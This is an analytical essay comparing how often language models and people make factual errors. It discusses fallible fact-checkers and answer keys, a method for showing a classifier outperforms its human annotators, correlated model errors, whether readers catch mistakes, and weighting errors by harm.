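In a separate test described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, and that these might have affected the two models differently.

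### How people go wrong

People who aren't looking for errors can overlook glaring ones. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions, some correct and some with planted errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Judges then chose the better of two answers. If ties count as half a win, the ratings imply that crowd workers would prefer a correct answer to an equally long one with several major errors only about 59% of the time. The figure is about 83% for people with master's degrees and 97% for GPT-4. Nobody told the judges to concentrate on facts, so a dedicated fact-checker would probably do much better.

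Expertise doesn't always prevent mistakes. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical professionals missed both major and minor errors when they first read chatbot answers, and often needed to do research before they could judge the answers. People seem much more consistent when they have a verified answer to compare against. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators who compared models' responses with verified answers agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.94 to 0.98.

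Experts can also miss errors when the source is in front of them. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of news summaries that people had labelled as faithful to the original articles or not. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same summaries, and two of the researchers reviewed 141 cases in which the models and the label didn't all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one collection and 55 of 63 from the other.

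Most of the clear mistakes in the labels were missed errors. When both models reported an unsupported claim in a summary labelled faithful, the reviewers agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases. In 34 of those cases, three experts had all given the summary full marks for consistency.

The reviewers may have been too ready to agree with the models, because they could see the models' explanations. They also didn't review any summary on which the models and the label agreed, so any mistakes all three shared stayed in the data. On the smaller collection, the new labels cut Gemini's apparent error rate from 12% to 4%, although its verdicts hadn't changed.

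Someone checking claims about his own life may be the closest thing to an idealised fact-checker. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models for his biography and marked the results from memory. He found no errors in 13 of them. Grok 4 made at least nine, including false claims that he had won certain awards and was interested in photography. Monperrus might misremember a date, but he is unlikely to be wrong about where he did his PhD. However, he can check only one person's biography this way.

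Monperrus then tested whether language models could mark the biographies for him. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, found 87.5% of the false claims, and 99% of its flags were right. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 0.93 out of 1. But he had given each model a list of the false claims he had already found, and it only had to spot which of them appeared in a biography. The score doesn't measure how well Gemini would find errors that weren't on the list.

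F1 scores are also hard to carry over from one text to another, because they depend on how common errors are. The checker with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an F1 score of 0.80 when 20% of claims are false, but only 0.38 when 2% are.

### Wrong answer keys

Many tests replace the checker with an answer key written by people or models, which can also be wrong. An error in the key usually makes a correct answer look wrong. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, someone who knows every answer will seem to get 3% wrong. With the same key, a model that is wrong 1% of the time will seem to be wrong about 4% of the time, and a person who is wrong 2% of the time will seem to be wrong about 5% of the time.

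Answer keys can be much worse than that. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) audited 375 items from two well-known tests of translating English into formal logic and found mistakes in about 42% of them. Correcting the mistakes raised leading models' accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points. Questions about simple facts probably have far fewer wrong keys, since logical translations are harder to write, but even a few would matter when comparing people and models that are rarely wrong.

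Mistakes in answer keys may not affect people and models equally. If a key contains a popular misconception, grading by it penalizes correct answers and favors whichever group repeats the misconception more often.

As models improve, mistakes in the test may account for a growing share of the errors counted against them. OpenAI believes that the original HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling" for the strongest models, meaning that flaws in the test and its marking leave little room to measure further progress. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional instead.

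### Showing that a system is better than its checkers

If people's verdicts define the truth, no system can be more accurate than they are, because every disagreement counts as the system's error. OpenAI addressed this by having someone review the disagreements, but the reviewer can also be wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) presents a way to show that a system is more accurate than the average person without knowing which verdicts are right. The method requires several people to judge the same items and relies on two assumptions.

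The method begins by limiting how accurate the people can be. Two people who are both right must agree. Suppose that each is right with probability *a*, and that one person's being right makes the other at least as likely to be right as usual. Both are then right at least *a*² of the time, so they must agree at least that often. Turned around, this means:

average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between two people)

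The fact-checkers in the Grok study agreed with one another on 64% of claims. If they were all equally accurate, each was right at most 80% of the time.

The next step is to compare the system with a pooled human verdict, such as a majority vote, to find a minimum for its accuracy. When the majority is wrong, this comparison counts a right answer from the system as an error and a repeat of the majority's mistake as correct. Xu and colleagues assume that the system is more likely to be right in these cases than to repeat the majority's mistake. If so, its true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the majority.

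Suppose pairs of fact-checkers agree on 81% of claims, and a model agrees with the majority on 93%. On average, the fact-checkers are right at most 90% of the time, and the model is right at least 93% of the time. The model is therefore more accurate than the average fact-checker, even though nobody knows which verdicts are correct.

Xu and colleagues applied this to a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five people had judged each of 10,000 pairs of sentences. The average person's accuracy was at most 87.9%, or 90.4% by a more cautious calculation, while a system called SemBERT agreed with the pooled verdicts on 91.9% of the pairs. They were over 99.9% confident that SemBERT was better. In a smaller test of whether a text was positive or negative, another system also scored higher, but they were only 62% confident that it was better.

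Xu and colleagues tested the assumptions by asking ten people to name the most common colour or shape in 100 computer-generated pictures, where the right answer was known. Both assumptions held, but they are less likely to hold for factual questions. Language models learn from human writing, so on a question about a popular misconception, a model may be more likely to repeat the majority's mistake than to correct it. Its agreement with the majority would then overstate its accuracy. The assumption about people can fail when they have different specialisms. If a lawyer and a doctor are each right mostly where the other is wrong, they will rarely agree, and the method will underestimate the accuracy of both. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of items with known answers.

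Even if both assumptions hold, the method shows only that a system is better than the average checker. The best checker, or the majority vote, could still be more accurate than the system. To rule that out, an evaluator needs claims that someone already knows to be true or false, such as errors planted in a text or facts about the evaluator's own life.

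## Whether equal error rates mean equal reliability

Even if a model and a person are each wrong 2% of the time, a reader could have good reason to rely on one more than the other. The mistakes of one might be harder to notice, do more harm or mislead thousands of people in the same way. An error rate doesn't measure these differences, whichever comparison class the evaluator chooses.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their weirdness, not their frequency or severity. Amodei similarly remarked that models hallucinate in more surprising ways than people do. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge or when they are tired, and someone who makes mistakes in calculus will often admit to not knowing it. Institutions have adapted to such mistakes. For example, casinos rotate dealers,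 and hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery. According to Schneier and Sanders, language models' errors come at seemingly random times, don't cluster around particular topics, and sound as confident as their correct answers. If so, a reader can't tell when to be careful.

Their claim about clustering is too strong. For instance, in the chatbot conversations that Ren and colleagues marked, hallucinations were about twice as common for mathematics and dates as overall. But models' errors may cluster where people wouldn't think to look.

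### Different kinds of mistakes

In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, three researchers at Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper publisher, sorted 234 of its correction articles from 2020 to 2023 by type of error.

| Type of error | Example (printed, then correct) | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | Washington State, Oregon | 57 |
| Wrong phrase | Imposed sanctions on Deloitte, criticised KPMG | 30 |
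| Wrong number with the right number of digits | 30 million yen, 35 million yen | 29 |
| Wrong date | June 2020, June 2021 | 24 |
| *Misconverted characters* | Honda, spelled with the wrong second character | 23 |
| Word with a similar meaning | Sales, operating profit | 18 |
| *Wrong magnitude* | 2 tons, 20,000 tons | 15 |
| Word with the opposite meaning | Youth employment, youth unemployment | 14 |
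| *Wrong unit or period* | Per barrel, per gallon | 11 |
| Other wrong word | Proposed a budget, expected to propose one | 9 |
| Grammatical error | "11th 1st", November 1st | 4 |

The three types in italics account for 49 of the corrections, or 21%. Misconverted characters can occur in typed Japanese because the writer types a word by its sound, and the software may convert it into the characters for a different word that sounds the same.

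The researchers then looked for the same three types in 620 wrong answers from two collections of model hallucinations, and found one case. A wrong number usually had the right number of digits, and a wrong name was often of the same kind as the correct one, such as a different former prime minister.

The corrections come from one newspaper in one language, and they include only errors that someone noticed and the newspaper chose to correct. The two sets of text also differ in ways unrelated to who wrote them. For example, a news article about oil prices offers many more chances to confuse barrels with gallons than a short answer to a general knowledge question does. In one of the two collections, the compilers also induced the hallucinations deliberately. Most of the corrections, such as those of names and dates, concern mistakes that models make too.

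Still, the pattern is plausible, and doctors make similar mistakes. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, the study of poisoning records, doctors' typical errors included writing milligrams instead of grams and miscopying "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) as "pericardial effusion" (fluid around the heart).

The tasks that are hard for people also differ from those that are hard for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary tasks, such as counting mugs in a picture, and compared their results with those of people who had attempted a larger set of such tasks. Across 19 types of task, the harder a type was for people, the easier it tended to be for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models struggled to count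 objects and read text in pictures, which people found easy. The researchers had kept only tasks that at least one model failed, so the result is better evidence of which types are hard for each side than of who is better overall. Most of the tasks also didn't test knowledge of the world.

Judging a model by an exam written for people is risky. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such exams are valid tests of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. An examiner who asks a trainee pharmacist 50 well-chosen questions can infer a lot about how the trainee would answer thousands of others, because trainees' misunderstandings are familiar. A model with the same score might fail a question the examiner never thought to ask because no trainee would get it wrong.

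### Whether readers notice

A reader who catches an error usually loses some time, but an error she misses may become a false belief. If a model and a person each make 20 false claims in 1,000, and readers catch 5 of the model's and 15 of the person's, they could be left with 15 false beliefs from the model but only 5 from the person.

Confident writing makes errors harder to catch. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, told models to answer either authoritatively or as if unsure of the subject. They then compared crowd workers' verdicts with their own more careful marking. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in the assertive answers. They also thought the unsure answers contained more factual errors than answers written without either instruction, but the researchers had found fewer. The models are now very old, but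 there is no obvious reason readers would have become less susceptible to a confident tone.

More recent experiments suggest that readers still miss many errors. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people reviewed an AI assistant's advice on everyday decisions, such as which earbuds to buy. Each person saw one answer that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its source. Six people identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the factual error. Zheng and colleagues therefore left factual errors out of the main experiment, which had 180 participants. Some of these participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. They spent less time reviewing its advice than the others and accepted more of the faulty answers unchanged, perhaps because they felt it had understood them.

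These results are hard to reconcile with what people say about their own habits. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time. People may well check some answers, but the answers they check may not include the wrong ones.

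How well readers catch errors depends on what they know. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were less accurate when it was wrong, while those who knew more about chatbots were more accurate. Computer engineering students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) mostly reported catching hallucinations about coding and other technical topics. That may be partly because they asked about those topics most, but it fits the idea that people miss errors in subjects they don't know, where they most need help.

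Professionals who check work in their own field can do much better. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to spot because nothing on the page was wrong. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who used the draft removed the false claim, and the sixth, who was the least experienced, left it in.

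Users' complaints are a poor guide to how often models fail. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that went wrong, the user gave no sign of a problem. The figure was 50% when the user wrote more than one message. The failures included misunderstood requests as well as false claims, and some users may have noticed the problem and left. When newer models answered 2,000 of the same requests, they failed less than 10% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the original answers. Potts and Sudhof report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no users saw the new answers, so none could have objected to them.

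People's mistakes often go unreported too, as Maier found with newspapers. To show that readers catch human errors more often than model errors, an experimenter would have to plant both kinds in similar text and hide who wrote it. Neither Hosking et al. nor Zheng et al. did this.

### One mistake told to many people

A colleague who gets a fact wrong misleads the person who asked her, but a model may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Suppose 1,000 people have the same yes-or-no question. If each asks a different colleague, and the colleagues are independently wrong 3% of the time, an average of 30 people get a wrong answer. If they all ask a model that is wrong on 3% of questions and always answers a given question the same way, the average is also 30, but all 1,000 people get a wrong answer on 3% of questions and nobody does on the rest.

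Scattered mistakes are easier to correct by asking several people. Someone who asks three of the colleagues and goes with the majority will be wrong about 0.3% of the time (3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ ≈ 0.003), whereas asking the model three times leaves the risk at 3%. Some harms also grow faster than the number of people misled. For example, a town can hold a fair election if 3% of its voters have the wrong date, but not if all of them do.

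The best models' mistakes recur. When Kelly and colleagues gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same task four times, it failed at least once on 2.5% of tasks and all four times on 2.1%. If its failures had been random, it would have failed at least once on about 8.5% of tasks and almost never all four times. Asking again would rarely have exposed a mistake. A weaker model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was much less consistent. It failed at least once on 47% of tasks and all four times on 16%. Asking a slightly different question might help more. The tasks came in groups of four close variants, and when one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one variant.

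Asking a different model may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. A model used to grade others against its own answers will therefore accept any mistake it shares with them.

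But picking at random may be the wrong baseline. Asked for the capital of Australia, many people who don't know will independently choose Sydney. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan, one of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, reanalysed that paper's data, allowing for how difficult each answer option was. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot common to all the models would look like a hard question. They concluded that the data could not settle which explanation was right.

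Someone who wants a second opinion has little reason to care why two models share a mistake. The cause matters more when comparing models with people, because a question that is misleading to everyone would also lead many colleagues to make the same mistake.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), three older language models forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have a correlation of 1. The human range comes from other research, which may have used different questions or methods.

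### Human mistakes are shared too

People also repeat their own mistakes and one another's. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people who got a reasoning question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong when they saw it again. Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that had never happened, and three of the four people who answered named a real treaty. When the AI drafts of emergency discharge notes left something out, 58% of the notes doctors wrote by hand for the same patients left it out too, perhaps because it wasn't important.

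The objection about repeated mistakes also depends on the comparison class. It counts against a model when we compare it with a thousand separate colleagues, but much less when we compare it with a newspaper or encyclopedia, which gives all its readers the same mistake. Publishers also rarely sound unsure of what they print, whereas some models do express doubt. Claude models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show that readers could use hedging as a warning of mistakes.

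A recurring mistake is at least easier to find and fix. An evaluator can put the same question to a model hundreds of times, and a company that corrects the model corrects it for every user, whereas nobody can retrain a thousand people overnight. Claude Fable 5.1 got 85.7% of Kelly and colleagues' tasks right on a single attempt, and its successor, Fable 5.2, got 93.4%. But the company first has to learn of the mistake, which is difficult if few users complain, and then act on it.

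### Weighting errors by harm

A source that makes fewer errors can still do more harm. In this invented example, a model and a person each answer 1,000 questions about medicines, and a serious error counts as 20 times as harmful as a minor one.

| | Minor errors | Serious errors | All errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 17 | 3 | 20 | 17 + 3 × 20 = 77 |
| Person | 29 | 1 | 30 | 29 + 1 × 20 = 49 |

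The person makes 50% more errors than the model but does about a third less harm. This result depends on how much worse a serious error is than a minor one. If it is less than six times as bad, the model does less harm.

The comparison also depends on which errors readers catch. If they notice two of the model's three serious errors in time and none of the other errors, the harm from the model's errors falls to 37, and the model is again the better source. To compare the two properly, an evaluator would need to multiply the number of errors of each kind by the share that readers miss and by the harm each error does.

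Evaluators more often sort errors into a few grades. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), a test of AI-written research papers, a model labels wrong numbers and fabricated results as major errors and imprecise wording as minor. These labels are easy to apply, but the harm an error does depends on how the reader uses the information. A wrong number in a dosing table could kill someone, while a wrong count of hospitals surveyed in a footnote probably wouldn't matter.

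In the study of poisoning records, the ranking depended on the measure. Senior doctors who didn't know who had written each record rated DeepSeek's records highest for quality on average (24.1 out of 25), followed by the physicians' (23.9) and GPT-5.1's (23.3). But the physicians' records contained the fewest errors and DeepSeek's the most. Weighting the errors by harm would not have changed that order, because the average harm per error was almost the same for all three.

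The most harmful errors matter most but are the hardest to compare. Of 256 records from each source, two by physicians, five by GPT-5.1 and eight by DeepSeek could have caused permanent harm or worse. The researchers reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.02), but a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the true rates for physicians and GPT-5.1 matched those observed, reliably telling them apart would take about 1,500 records from each.
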